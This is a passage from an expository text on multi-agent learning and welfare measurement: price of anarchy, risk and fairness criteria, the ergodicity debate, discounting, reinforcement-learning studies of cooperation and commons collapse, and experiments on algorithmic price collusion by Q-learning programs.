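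The range of 1.15 to 1.21 therefore applies only to the worst value of w. The average price of anarchy is about 1.15 at w = 2 and does not exceed 1.21 at any w. At w = 1, the two pure equilibria are equally good and the average price of anarchy is 1.

The price of anarchy is the same however the agents learn, but the average price of anarchy requires a learning rule that converges. *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games* (Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues, 2024) proves that a family of learning rules, including gradient descent and replicator dynamics, converges to Nash equilibria in potential games. One can therefore calculate the average price of anarchy for each rule and compare the results.

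Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2007) defined the price of total anarchy for agents who may never settle into an equilibrium. The ordinary price of anarchy is based on the worst equilibrium, while this measure is based on the worst pattern of play in which no agent has regret. The two are equal in several broad classes of games. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) finds that learners using one algorithm, optimistic mirror descent, either come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium or achieve higher welfare than a standard price-of-anarchy guarantee.

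Having no regret is a weak requirement, however. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) describe two agents who each choose one of two machines, where the cost of using a machine equals the number of agents on it. Each agent can also pay a pointless fee of, say, 0.1. Suppose they swap machines every round, so that they never collide, and always pay the fee. Each then pays 1.1 per round. An agent who stayed on one machine would collide half the time and pay 1.5 on average, even without the fee, so neither has regret. Yet each could save 0.1 every round by not paying the fee. A worst case over all no-regret play includes behaviour like this, which few learners would keep up.

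### Ratios depend on where zero is

Piliouras and colleagues object to all these ratios, including the average one that Piliouras helped introduce. Adding the same amount to every payoff changes the ratios, even though it leaves incentives and replicator trajectories unchanged.

In one of their games, each agent's cost is 1 in the good equilibrium and 2 in the bad one. About 74% of starting points lead to the good equilibrium, so the average price of anarchy is 1.26. Subtracting 0.99 from every cost doesn't change how the agents learn, but it lowers the two equilibrium costs to 0.01 and 1.01 and raises the average price of anarchy to about 27. The average grows without bound as the amount subtracted approaches 1.

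The usual guarantees avoid this by restricting the form of the costs. If x agents use a resource and each has a cost of ax + b, with a and b non-negative, the price of anarchy is at most 5/2. Piliouras and colleagues give the example of a machine that takes one second for the first job and two for each later one, because it needs a second to reset. They model its cost as 2x − 1, which is positive whenever there is at least one job but has a negative b. Allowing such costs removes any upper limit on the price of anarchy, even with two agents and two strategies each.

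Learners also avoid some of the equilibria that reach the guaranteed bound of 5/2. In one example, three agents each choose between a bundle of three resources and a bundle of two. Each agent's cost is 5 if all choose the larger bundle and 2 if all choose the smaller. An agent who switches alone from the all-large profile still has a cost of 5, so that profile is a Nash equilibrium. But the smaller bundle has a strictly lower expected cost whenever another agent chooses it with positive probability. Replicator dynamics therefore converge to the all-small profile from every starting point where all strategies are in use, and the average price of anarchy is 1.

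Some shifts in payoffs reverse which outcome is better, as the unavoidable loss of 10 did in the three-agent ring. The same happens in the stag hunt if each hunter loses 4 whenever the partner hunts stag. Both hunters learn exactly as before, but each now gets 1 at stag-stag and 2 at hare-hare, which makes this the w-coordination game with w = 2. Hare-hare has the larger basin in both games but is the better outcome only in the coordination game, so the average price of anarchy is 1.15 there and 1.79 in the stag hunt.

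An observer therefore needs separate evidence about what the payoffs are worth to the agents. With it, a ratio makes sense if zero has a natural meaning, as it does for travel time. Otherwise a difference is safer. Under replicator dynamics, the hunters' expected total is 4.42 below the maximum, and adding the same constant to every payoff does not change this gap.

Piliouras and colleagues also compare each agent's cost with the lowest expected cost it could guarantee if all the others worked together against it. Suppose ten agents share two machines, and each agent's cost is the number of agents on its machine. If all ten use the same machine, the total cost is 100, which is twice the minimum of 50 and within the bound of 5/2. But each agent's cost is 10, whereas choosing a machine at random would have guaranteed an expected cost of no more than 5.5. In the stag hunt, hare-hare gives each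 hunter 2, the same amount a hunter can guarantee by hunting hare.

None of the equilibrium ratios covers learners whose strategies never settle. Suppose a large population chooses between two identical roads, and the travel time on a road used by a share x of drivers is xᵖ. The only equilibrium is an even split, which also minimizes average travel time, so the price of anarchy is 1. Piliouras and colleagues prove that multiplicative weights with a large enough step size instead leads to a two-day cycle. With very large steps, nearly everyone takes one road one day and the other road the next, and the average journey takes almost 2ᵖ times as long as under an even split, or almost eight times as long for p = 3. A comparison of attractors therefore has to use each attractor's time-averaged welfare, even when the game has an equilibrium.

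### The stag hunt's scores

In the stag hunt, the total payoff is 10 if both hunt stag and 4 otherwise. When the hunters choose stag with probabilities x and y, the expected total is 4 + 6xy. The table compares expected welfare before and after learning, using this formula and the probabilities of hare worked out earlier.

| Model | Expected total at the start | Probability of hare | Expected total in the end |
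|---|---|---|---|
| Two hunters, best-response dynamics | 5.5 | 5/6 | 5.0 |
| Two hunters, replicator dynamics | 5.5 | 0.736 | 5.58 |
| One population, replicator dynamics | 6.0 | 2/3 | 6.0 |
| Random walk on pure profiles | 5.5 | 7/12 | 6.5 |
| Best replies with very rare errors | Any | 1 | 4.0 |

In these models, learning helps the average pair little. Two hunters who follow the replicator equation gain 0.08 on average over their random starting strategies, and best-response learners lose 0.5. Only the random walk brings a clear gain, and its expected total is still 3.5 below the maximum.

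These scores also depend on the prior, which is uncertain. If its density can be anywhere between half and twice the uniform density, the expected total under replicator dynamics lies between 4.8 and 7.2. That range is almost as wide as the gap between the highest and lowest final scores in the table.

About three in four settled pairs get a total of 4 and the rest get 10, so none gets the expected total of 5.58. The median total is 4 in each of the first four models, even though the expected total varies from 5.0 to 6.5.

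### Tails and dominance

A mean can hide a rare disaster. One remedy is to report a low quantile, such as the 5% quantile, which is the lowest total that at least 5% of runs fall at or below. Another is to report expected shortfall, the average total over a given share of the worst runs. The table compares three hypothetical learning rules.

| Rule | Total welfare | Mean | 5% quantile | Mean of the worst 10% |
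|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 in every run | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| B | 7 in 96% of runs, 0 in 4% | 6.72 | 7 | 4.2 |
| C | 7 in 96% of runs, −50 in 4% | 4.72 | 7 | −15.8 |

The quantile ranks B and C equally and puts both above A, because it excludes anything that happens in fewer than 5% of runs. Expected shortfall reflects the size of the loss, but it is harder to estimate, since ten independent runs of rule C have a 66% chance of never reaching the bad attractor.

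All these measures require a choice of percentage, and people who choose differently may rank the rules differently. Stochastic dominance avoids this choice in some cases. One distribution first-order dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching each level of welfare, and a higher probability for some level. Anyone who prefers more welfare to less will then prefer the dominant distribution, whatever their attitude to risk. The stag hunt models all have the same two possible outcomes, so a lower probability of hare is enough for dominance. The random walk therefore dominates replicator dynamics, which dominates best-response learning.

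Second-order dominance can also rank some distributions that first-order dominance cannot. One distribution second-order dominates another if its expected shortfall is at least as high for every share of the worst runs, and higher for some. Everyone who dislikes risk will prefer the dominant distribution. For example, a guaranteed total of 6 dominates the lottery that two replicator learners face, because 6 exceeds the lottery's mean of 5.58. A guaranteed total of 5 is above the lottery's worst outcome but below its mean, so neither dominates the other, and the choice between them depends on how much one dislikes risk.

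Suppose the members of the single population never learned, so the share of stag hunters stayed at its initial value x. The average total per pair would be 4 + 6x², and with x uniform between 0 and 1, the mean over populations would be 6. Learning leaves that mean unchanged but moves every population's average to 4 or 10. The distribution without learning therefore second-order stochastically dominates the one with learning, so a risk-averse observer would prefer that these agents did not learn.

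### Averaging over agents and over histories

So far, each history has had a single score, the total payoff, which does not show how the agents share it. Suppose two agents can settle on either of two conventions, as in the Battle of the Sexes, one with payoffs of (3, 1) and the other with payoffs of (1, 3). They can also take turns, so that each agent averages 2.

If we care about the worse-off agent, it matters whether we average over histories or compare agents first. An *ex ante* evaluation computes each agent's expected payoff over histories and then compares the agents, while an *ex post* evaluation compares the agents within each history and then averages the results.

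| Arrangement | Expected total | Smaller of the two expected payoffs (ex ante) | Average of the smaller payoff (ex post) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (3, 1) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 1) or (1, 3) with equal odds | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Taking turns | 4 | 2 | 2 |

All three have the same total. The lottery scores as well as taking turns ex ante, because both agents expect 2, but ex post it scores no better than always favouring the first agent, because one agent gets 1 in every history.

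Taking turns gives agents equal payoffs only if the turns are short compared with the period that matters to them. In the three-agent ring with ever longer stays, the agents also take turns at the highest payoff, but their average payoffs never become equal.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for using the total. He assumed that individuals and society all rank lotteries by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. He proved that social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. With such a sum, it makes no difference whether expectations are taken before or after adding across individuals.

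The theorem does not determine the weights, which is a practical problem for learning programs. A programmer can double one agent's rewards without changing any equilibrium, and the sum will then give that agent twice the weight. Doubling the rewards also makes the agent learn faster under the replicator equation, so it can change both which attractor the group reaches and that attractor's score.

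Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that society should rank lotteries by expected utility. Suppose only one of two equally deserving people can receive a good. Giving it to the first is as good as giving it to the second, so expected utility implies that tossing a coin is no better than simply giving it to one of them. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both people a fair chance. In the table, his view supports the ex ante score, which ranks the lottery over conventions above a fixed (3, 1).

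One problem for the ex ante view is that it seems to justify tossing the coin again after the outcome is known. Suppose the group reaches (3, 1). A new lottery between the conventions would again give both agents an expected payoff of 2, so the same argument would apply after every toss. Mark Machina answered in 1989 that past risks still count. A mother who has tossed a coin to decide which child gets a treat has already been fair and does not owe the loser a second toss.

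When learning is deterministic, the starting state fixes the convention, and the odds are equal only in the observer's prior. An agent that was always going to end up with 1 arguably never had a fair chance. Diamond's argument is therefore stronger when real randomness selects the convention, or when someone draws the starting state by lot.

### The case for judging final outcomes

Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 for evaluating final outcomes. In the lottery over conventions, everybody knows that one agent will get 3 and the other 1, but nobody knows which agent will get 3. If an evaluator would prefer (2, 2) to either outcome after learning who had won, not yet knowing the winner is no reason to judge differently, so the evaluator should prefer taking turns from the beginning.

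Fleurbaey's criterion scores each final outcome by its equally distributed equivalent, the payoff that would be just as good if everyone received it, and then averages these scores over the possible histories. For example, if an outcome's goodness is the sum of the square roots of the payoffs, (3, 1) is as good as giving each agent 1.87. The lottery then scores 1.87 and taking turns scores 2.

This approach can overrule the agents' unanimous preference. A certain payoff of 1.9 each scores higher than the lottery, but two agents who care only about expected payoffs would both choose the lottery, which gives each an expected payoff of 2. Fleurbaey replies that they agree only because they don't know how the lottery will turn out. With full information, one of them would object, and the evaluator already knows this without knowing which one.

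Judging final outcomes also favours risks that everyone shares. Each agent expects 2 from the lottery over conventions and also from an even chance of (3, 3) or (1, 1). Under Fleurbaey's criterion the shared risk scores 2, because neither agent ever gets less than the other. But the total is then 6 or 2 instead of always 4, so someone who wants to avoid a collapse in total welfare would prefer the lottery over conventions. Aversion to inequality and aversion to disaster can therefore lead to opposite choices. This conflict does not arise in the stag hunt, because both hunters receive the same payoff in each of its two stable outcomes.

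### Should time averages replace expectations?

The physicist Ole Peters objects to averaging over histories. In his view, each person lives through only one history, so what matters is how that person fares over time. He argues in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019) that careful attention to whether a process is ergodic would resolve many puzzles in economics.

In a simple gamble that illustrates the argument, a fair coin multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, so after 100 rounds it is about 131 times the original amount. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a player with 50 of each keeps only about 0.5% of the original amount. Only about 14% of players end up ahead. Growth measured over time is therefore a better guide than growth in expected wealth to what a typical player will experience.

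*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) replies that expected utility theory makes no assumption about ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions, including those for one-time decisions, and the ranking makes sense even if nobody receives the expected value. A utility function can represent a person's dislike of the gamble's long odds.

They also give a counterexample to ranking processes by their growth rates. Someone starts with $10,000 and faces three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves less than half a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise by 10 to the power −200,000. B has the lower average growth rate because its rare loss is so extreme. But it turns the $10,000 into $10 million with probability above 99.9%, so almost everyone would choose it.

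The result depends on the short horizon. Over 100,000 rounds, B would almost certainly have several of its extreme losses and end up below A, although both amounts would be practically zero. The growth rate predicts the typical outcome well only when there is enough time for the rare events to occur. Doctor and colleagues add that people also care about what they can consume in the meantime, so they would need more information than even a reliable growth rate provides.

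The two sides also disagree about an experiment by David Meder and colleagues, which Peters cites as support. Participants chose between gambles that either added to their wealth or multiplied it, and they were more cautious with the multiplicative gambles. Doctor and colleagues object that the analysis treated each choice as if it were the only one, although the final payment was based on ten rounds drawn at random from 312. Multiplicative gambles are also harder to assess, which could have made people more cautious. Peters (2020) replied to their criticisms.

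A more basic problem with applying the proposal to societies of learners is that they can have several attractors with different time averages, such as the 4 and the 10 of the stag hunt. In the coin gamble, nearly every player has the same long-run growth rate, so a single time average describes them all. Someone choosing a learning rule before the start of the stag hunt still has to decide how to weigh the two possible outcomes, and their time averages don't determine those weights.

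Peters's warning does apply to how one interprets the result. Doctor and colleagues quote Peters as accepting an average over many systems if they share their resources. If a thousand independent pairs of replicator learners pooled their payoffs, each pair would receive close to 5.58, with a standard error of about 0.08. A single society cannot pool its payoff with those from histories that did not happen, so its members should consider the distribution of payoffs as well as the mean.

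### Discounting and the cost of getting there

A long-run average ignores everything that happens before learners settle, however long that takes. In the stag hunt one can calculate what this leaves out. Suppose two hunters follow the replicator equation and both start with the same probability x of hunting stag, above 2/3. At each moment their total is 6(1 − x²) below the maximum, and x rises at a rate of x(1 − x)(3x − 2). Dividing the first expression by the second and integrating up to x = 1 gives the total loss on the way to stag-stag:

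3 ln x − 5 ln(3x − 2).

The loss is about 1.5 from a start at 0.9, 10.4 from 0.7 and 33 from 0.667. All three starts lead to the same long-run score of 10. With a step size of 0.1, one unit of time is ten rounds, so the pair that starts at 0.7 loses about as much as it later earns in ten rounds.

In routing, small steps prevent the inefficient cycles, but Piliouras and colleagues point out that they also lengthen the transition. With m roads and delays that grow like the pth power of traffic, the usual guarantees require a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as m²ᵖ. For ten roads and p = 3, this is on the order of a million rounds. A designer who judged the rule only by where it ends up would overlook how long the transition takes.

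Discounting counts each round slightly less than the one before. Suppose a group earns W₀ per round until it switches to another convention, and W₁ afterwards. If it switches with probability λ in each round and the discount rate is r, with both small, its discounted average is

(rW₀ + λW₁) / (r + λ).

The table applies this to the earlier groups of ten hunters, with an error rate of 1%. It shows the total per pair, excluding payoff lost directly to errors. A group that copies the top earner takes about 2,000 rounds on average to leave hare, whereas a group of best-responders takes about 500,000 to leave stag.

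| Group | r = 1% | r = 0.1% | r = 0.01% | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the top earner, starts with hare | 4.3 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 10 |
| Best-responds, starts with stag | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 4 |

The first group is far ahead on the long-run average, but the second is ahead at all three discount rates. The ranking reverses because best-responding hunters take so long to abandon their good convention that anyone who discounts even slightly gives little weight to what follows.

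Discounting also gives a definite score when a time average never settles, as with agent 1's payoff in the ring game. That score depends on when one starts counting, because a single stay can last longer than the period that carries most of the weight in the discounted sum.

Discounting has long been disputed. Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that it is wrong to value later enjoyments less merely because they come later. But r can also represent the probability that the game ends after any given round, for example because someone replaces the agents or changes the rules. An observer who values all rounds equally then gets the same formula. If the hunters' game has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending each round, the best-responding group will probably never reach the outcome that its long-run average reflects.

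## What do experiments with reinforcement learners show?

Most of the agents described so far know what each of their actions would have earned, at least on average. A reinforcement learner has to try an action, observe the reward and adjust. Researchers can run thousands of these programs from different starting points and random seeds to test directly whether the attractors and path dependence that the theory predicts appear in working software.

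### Value estimates, exploration and noise

A typical reinforcement learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward it can expect from taking action a in situation s. The situation might be the level of a fish stock or the prices that two firms charged in the last round. After receiving a reward r, the learner computes a prediction error,

E = r + γV − Q(s, a),

where V is its estimate of the value of the next situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much it cares about later rewards. It then adds αE to Q(s, a), where α is the learning rate. In Q-learning, V is the highest estimate for any action in the next situation.

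The learner must also explore, because it learns nothing about actions it never takes. Under softmax exploration, it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), so a higher β means less exploration. Under ε-greedy exploration, it chooses an action at random with probability ε and otherwise chooses the action with the highest estimate.

The state of a society of reinforcement learners includes their value estimates, the current situation and the schedule by which they reduce exploration. Chance enters through exploration, the environment and the other agents' choices.

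Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, study such learners by averaging the chance events away. Under softmax exploration, adding αE to an estimate multiplies exp(βQ) by exp(αβE). Write p(a) for the probability of action a in a given situation, and Ē(a) for the action's average prediction error, given how everyone currently behaves. One update is then

new p(a) = p(a) exp(αβĒ(a)) / Σ_b p(b) exp(αβĒ(b)).

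This is the multiplicative-weights formula, with αβ as the step size and the prediction error in place of the payoff. Some versions of the rule calculate the error by subtracting the value of the situation as a whole, which is the same for every action. Agents using these versions follow multiplicative weights exactly if they care only about the present reward. Other versions subtract the estimate for the action itself, which adds the pull towards random choice described earlier as forgetting.

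Barfuss (2024), in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, gives three settings in which the average is a fair description. In the first, agents store a very large batch of experiences and learn from all of them at once. In the second, they gather experience for a long time between changes of strategy. In the third, they have an accurate model of the environment and of the others' current behaviour, but not of how the others learn.

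### A commons that can collapse

Barfuss and colleagues apply the averaged equation to two agents who share an environment that is either prosperous or degraded. While it stays prosperous, the agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −2. Each defector also adds 10 percentage points to the probability that the environment collapses in that round. From the round of the collapse until the environment has recovered, each agent gets −5 per round. A degraded environment has a 1% chance of recovering each round, whatever the agents do.

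Two agents that always cooperate earn a total of 2 every round. If both always defect, the environment is prosperous in only one round in 21, and their total averages −9.6 per round in the long run.

From these numbers we can calculate the values of γ at which each outcome sustains itself. Against a cooperating partner, defecting raises the expected reward for the round from 1 to 2.2 but brings a 10% risk of a long period at −5, so defecting is no longer worthwhile when γ exceeds about 0.67. Against a defecting partner, cooperating lowers the expected reward for the round by 1.3 and reduces the risk of collapse only from 20% to 10%, so cooperating is worthwhile only when γ exceeds about 0.91. Between these values, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, so the risk of collapse turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game like the stag hunt.

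Barfuss and colleagues ran the equation from 250 random starting strategies at each discount factor γ. They report that all runs end in defection when γ is below about 0.7 and in cooperation when it is above about 0.85, and that both outcomes occur in between. These limits must be approximate, because the calculation above implies that the less common outcome's basin shrinks but persists somewhat beyond them. The agents cooperate without reciprocity, because their strategies depend only on the condition of the environment, not on what the partner did.

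Individual runs end close to either full cooperation or full defection. As γ rises through the middle range, only the sizes of the basins of attraction change, so more starting points lead to cooperation. Average cooperation across starting points therefore rises smoothly, while the quartiles jump from near full defection to near full cooperation.

Learning time also varies. Two trajectories that started close together near the border between the basins appeared to have converged after about 180 steps, but they stayed there for more than 200 further steps and then moved to opposite outcomes. At a γ of about 0.75, learning took roughly twice as long as at low values and ten times as long as at high ones. The system also shows hysteresis when γ slowly rises and falls during a run, as in the earlier exploration example.

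### How noise can teach cooperation

Averaging the learning dynamics reveals the attractors but removes the random fluctuations that move real learners between them. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn, 2023) compares the averaged dynamics with simulated learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to Barfuss and colleagues, the comparison showed that randomness in the learning process greatly helps agents learn to cooperate.

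Suppose two Q-learners remember what both did in the last round. Each gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If both always defect and the discount factor γ is 0.9, they correctly value defection at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and a single act of cooperation at 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the partner sometimes cooperates by accident, the values of both actions rise by the same amount, so the average gap stays at 1 and agents that follow the averaged equation go on defecting.

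Agents that learn from single samples can escape constant mutual defection. If both happen to explore cooperation in the same round after a mutual defection, each gets 4. With a learning rate of 0.3, each agent's estimate for cooperating rises from 9 to 9 + 0.3 × (4 + 9 − 9) = 10.2, above the 10 for defecting. Both now cooperate after every mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between cooperating and defecting and average 2.5 per round instead of 1.

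Further coincidences can teach them to cooperate after mutual cooperation as well. Win-stay, lose-shift is one strategy that would then sustain cooperation. An agent using it repeats its last action if it got 4 or 5 and switches otherwise. Two agents who have settled on this strategy value cooperation at 40. Defecting alone is worth only 38.3, because it leads to a round of mutual defection, and defecting at the same time as the partner is worth 37. With the same learning rate of 0.3, one accidental defection lowers the partner's estimate for cooperating to about 38.0, just below the 38.3 for defecting, so the partner defects the next time both have cooperated. Soon both defect at once, which lowers their estimates for defecting. If there are no more accidents, they cooperate in every round from the seventh after the accident. In this example, a single accident disturbs cooperation only briefly,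 although a single lucky coincidence can end steady defection.

This difference depends on the payoffs and the learning rate. With a learning rate below 0.25, one round in which both agents happen to cooperate is not enough, and attempts at cooperation that meet defection lower the estimated value of cooperation again before the next such round. If each agent picks a random action in 1% of rounds, both explore cooperation in the same round only about once in 40,000 rounds, so an experiment that stopped after 10,000 would probably find both agents steadily defecting.

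*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), which also studies Q-learning with one round of memory, finds that cooperation emerges under more restrictive conditions than stochastic stability implies. Persistent noise therefore may not always lead to cooperation, even eventually.

### Measuring stability in training runs

An averaged equation is rarely available for agents that use neural networks. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *Understanding Individual Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed studying the training runs themselves. They treat each agent's learning update as a dynamical system coupled to the other agents' updates and to the environment, without averaging out the noise.

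The journal version, *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2026), covers three kinds of learner. One keeps a table of Q-values, one adjusts its action probabilities directly (policy gradient), and one estimates Q-values with a neural network. The tasks are the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, the stag hunt, Chicken, and Simple Spread, in which three agents must each cover a different landmark without colliding.

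After discarding the early part of each run, researchers measure how widely the agents' parameters vary. They also estimate the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby trajectories separate. A negative value suggests convergence, a value near zero a cycle or neutral stability, and a positive value chaos. The fractal dimension describes the shape of the region the run visits. It is close to 0 for a point and 1 for a closed loop, and a fractional value above 1 is another sign of chaos. Recurrence plots mark the pairs of times at which a run was in nearly the same place.

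| Task | Spread of parameters | Lyapunov exponent | Fractal dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | About 0 | 0.44 |
| Matching pennies | 2.35 | 0.039 | 1.15 |
| Stag hunt | 0.55 | About 0 | 0.63 |
| Chicken | 0.12 | About 0 | 0.76 |
| Simple Spread | 0.96 | About 0 | 0.44 |

With small learning rates, the table-based and policy-gradient learners followed the replicator equation closely. The neural networks sometimes departed from it. In matching pennies, their cycles widened instead of repeating, and under ε-greedy exploration, the prisoner's dilemma had two resting points instead of one.

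The measures clearly distinguish matching pennies from the other tasks, but they are not enough to classify the rest. The prisoner's dilemma and Simple Spread have almost the same exponent and dimension, yet Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe the first as a stable fixed point and the second as a cycle sustained by noise. Only the spread of parameters differs much, and the two tasks have different parameters. The researchers interpret the positive exponent in matching pennies as cycling, although by their own definition it would indicate chaos. Because the figures are averages over eight seeds, they cannot show how many stag hunt runs ended with stag and how many with hare.

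Whether the neural networks cycled in matching pennies depended on their settings. A discount factor close to 1 suppressed the cycling. Learning came to rest when exploration ended completely, but cycled when a little exploration remained. The resting point was not an equilibrium, because an ε-greedy program that has stopped exploring plays a single action with certainty, and matching pennies has no pure equilibrium.

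### When the horizon changes the ranking

Even a good measure of stability can mislead if the run is too short. *AI-Farol* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) tests three run lengths in a version of Arthur's (1994) El Farol problem in which ten customers decide each round whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it is not too crowded. Unlike in the original problem, the bar can also learn what price to charge.

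Polenakis and colleagues paired four kinds of customer with four kinds of bar and ran each of the 16 pairings for 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds, with ten seeds each. The simplest customers average the past attendance they remember. The others update beliefs by Bayes' rule, use Q-learning, or use multiplicative weights, a no-regret method, to choose among several rules for attending. The bar charges a fixed price, forecasts demand by one of two statistical methods, or uses Q-learning. Social welfare is the customers' enjoyment minus the bar's operating costs. The price cancels out because it only moves money from customers to the bar.

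| Customers and bar | Measure | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, fixed price | Welfare | 36.6 | 34.4 | 34.1 |
| No-regret, fixed price | Attendance | 4.70 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| No-regret, fixed price | Welfare | 37.9 | 5.9 | −0.3 |
| No-regret, Q-learning bar | Bar's profit | 15.9 | 36.0 | 49.0 |
| No-regret, Q-learning bar | Welfare | 43.9 | 46.8 | 42.1 |

At ten rounds, a bar with a fixed price yields slightly more welfare with no-regret customers than with averaging ones. By 100 rounds it yields about a sixth as much, because the no-regret customers have learned that a visit is rarely worth the price. By 1,000 rounds almost nobody comes and the bar runs at a small loss.

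With the Q-learning bar, profit and welfare diverge later. Both rise between 10 and 100 rounds, but then profit rises by another third while welfare falls by a tenth. Polenakis and colleagues suggest that the bar keeps attracting customers after crowding has begun to reduce everyone's enjoyment. The fall in welfare is modest relative to the variation across seeds, which has a standard deviation of 8.3 at 1,000 rounds, or a standard error of about 2.6 for the mean. The researchers did not test the difference for significance.

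Profit is also a poor measure of welfare when pairings are compared at a single horizon. After 1,000 rounds, averaging customers paired with a fixed price produce the highest profit of all 16 pairings, 54.6, but six other pairings have equal or higher welfare. In the pairing with the second-highest welfare, 41.5, the bar earns only 8.7.

Polenakis and colleagues count at least four of the 16 pairings as qualitatively different at 1,000 rounds from what they were at 10 or 100. A result at one moderate horizon therefore describes a stage of learning, and calling it an outcome requires checking at least one much longer horizon. The usual signs of settling, such as low regret, are not enough. In a run with the Q-learning bar, the customers' average regret had almost vanished by round 300, but average attendance and profit for this pairing were still rising between rounds 100 and 1,000. Attendance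 also varied more across seeds as the runs grew longer. Different seeds could have been heading for different attractors, or they could have been at different points on the same path, and averages over whole runs cannot distinguish the two.

### Programs that set prices

Researchers have studied pricing more than any other economic case. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding that 27% of companies that sell repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning. Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that two Q-learning programs learned to charge well above the competitive price without communicating. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs.

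Each program chooses among 15 prices for a product that costs 1 to make. It observes both prices from the last round, so it can face 225 situations and keeps 3,375 value estimates, one for each price in each situation. A collusion index is 0 at the equilibrium price of the one-round game, 1.473, and 1 at the price that maximises joint profit, 1.925. Training lasts two million rounds, and the programs explore less as it proceeds.

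The average index was 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775. If both firms charge that price, the demand formula implies that their joint profit rises from 0.45 to 0.64, while the customers' surplus falls from 0.72 to 0.44. Welfare is 44% higher than in equilibrium if it is measured as the sum of the learners' payoffs, but 6% lower if it also includes the customers' surplus.

Chance has a large effect on this result, since the index had a standard deviation of 0.18 across pairs with identical settings. Programs that chose among the 15 prices at random would score about 0.50, so a high index alone is not evidence that the programs have learned to coordinate.

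Initial values matter because a program rarely revisits most of its estimates. Starting estimates that are too high can alone lead the programs to high prices, which Calvano and colleagues called "spurious" in a later paper. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) therefore tests both optimistic and pessimistic starting values and averages the results over 4,000 runs.

Varying the number of available prices shows how much a program can leave unlearned. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso divided the same price range into smaller steps and kept training at two million rounds.

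| Prices on the grid | Estimates per program | Average index |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1 million | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8 million | 0.23 |

With 200 prices, a program has four times as many estimates as training rounds, so it cannot try most of its options even once. The standard deviation across pairs falls from 0.13 on the coarsest grid to below 0.003 on the two finest. The seed therefore strongly affects the result on the coarsest grid but has little effect on the two finest, where the starting values and the exploration schedule probably determine most of the result.

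The exploration schedule also affects prices. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) studies programs with no memory of past prices and a constant exploration rate. When both happen to charge a high price, each earns more and raises its estimate of what a high price earns, much as the two defectors learned to cooperate after a lucky coincidence. The index falls when the programs explore more or update at different times. At very high exploration rates it rises again, but only because random choices include many high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites earlier work in which prices became competitive once exploration favoured low prices.

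### From trained programs to fixed rules

When training ends, each program becomes a fixed rule that sets its next price based on the last pair of prices. Two such rules form a deterministic system with 225 states, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed it from every state. For each of 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, all 225 states led to a single attractor, either a constant pair of prices or a cycle. Chance early in training affects which rules a pair learns, but the trained pair's starting prices usually don't affect where it ends up.

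This changes how to interpret Calvano and colleagues' best-known test. When they forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the rival cut its price too, and then both returned to the high price. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness, which would deter price cuts as threats do in a human cartel. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern, but in 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival also cut its price after a forced price increase. A pair with only one attractor returns to it after any disturbance.

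They then matched trained programs with partners from other runs, without further learning, and the average index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Eschenbaum and colleagues had found a similar collapse, except when each program could see only its own last price. In that case, collusion survived the change of partner. Different kinds of program may not coordinate at all. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a language-model agent tried to establish high prices with a Q-learner, but the Q-learner did not respond and no sustained collusion emerged.

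### Have the programs simply not finished learning?

Several economists argue that the programs keep prices high because they have not learned that undercutting is profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested programs that maximized only immediate profit. When these programs also updated their profit estimates for prices they had not charged, prices fell to the competitive level.

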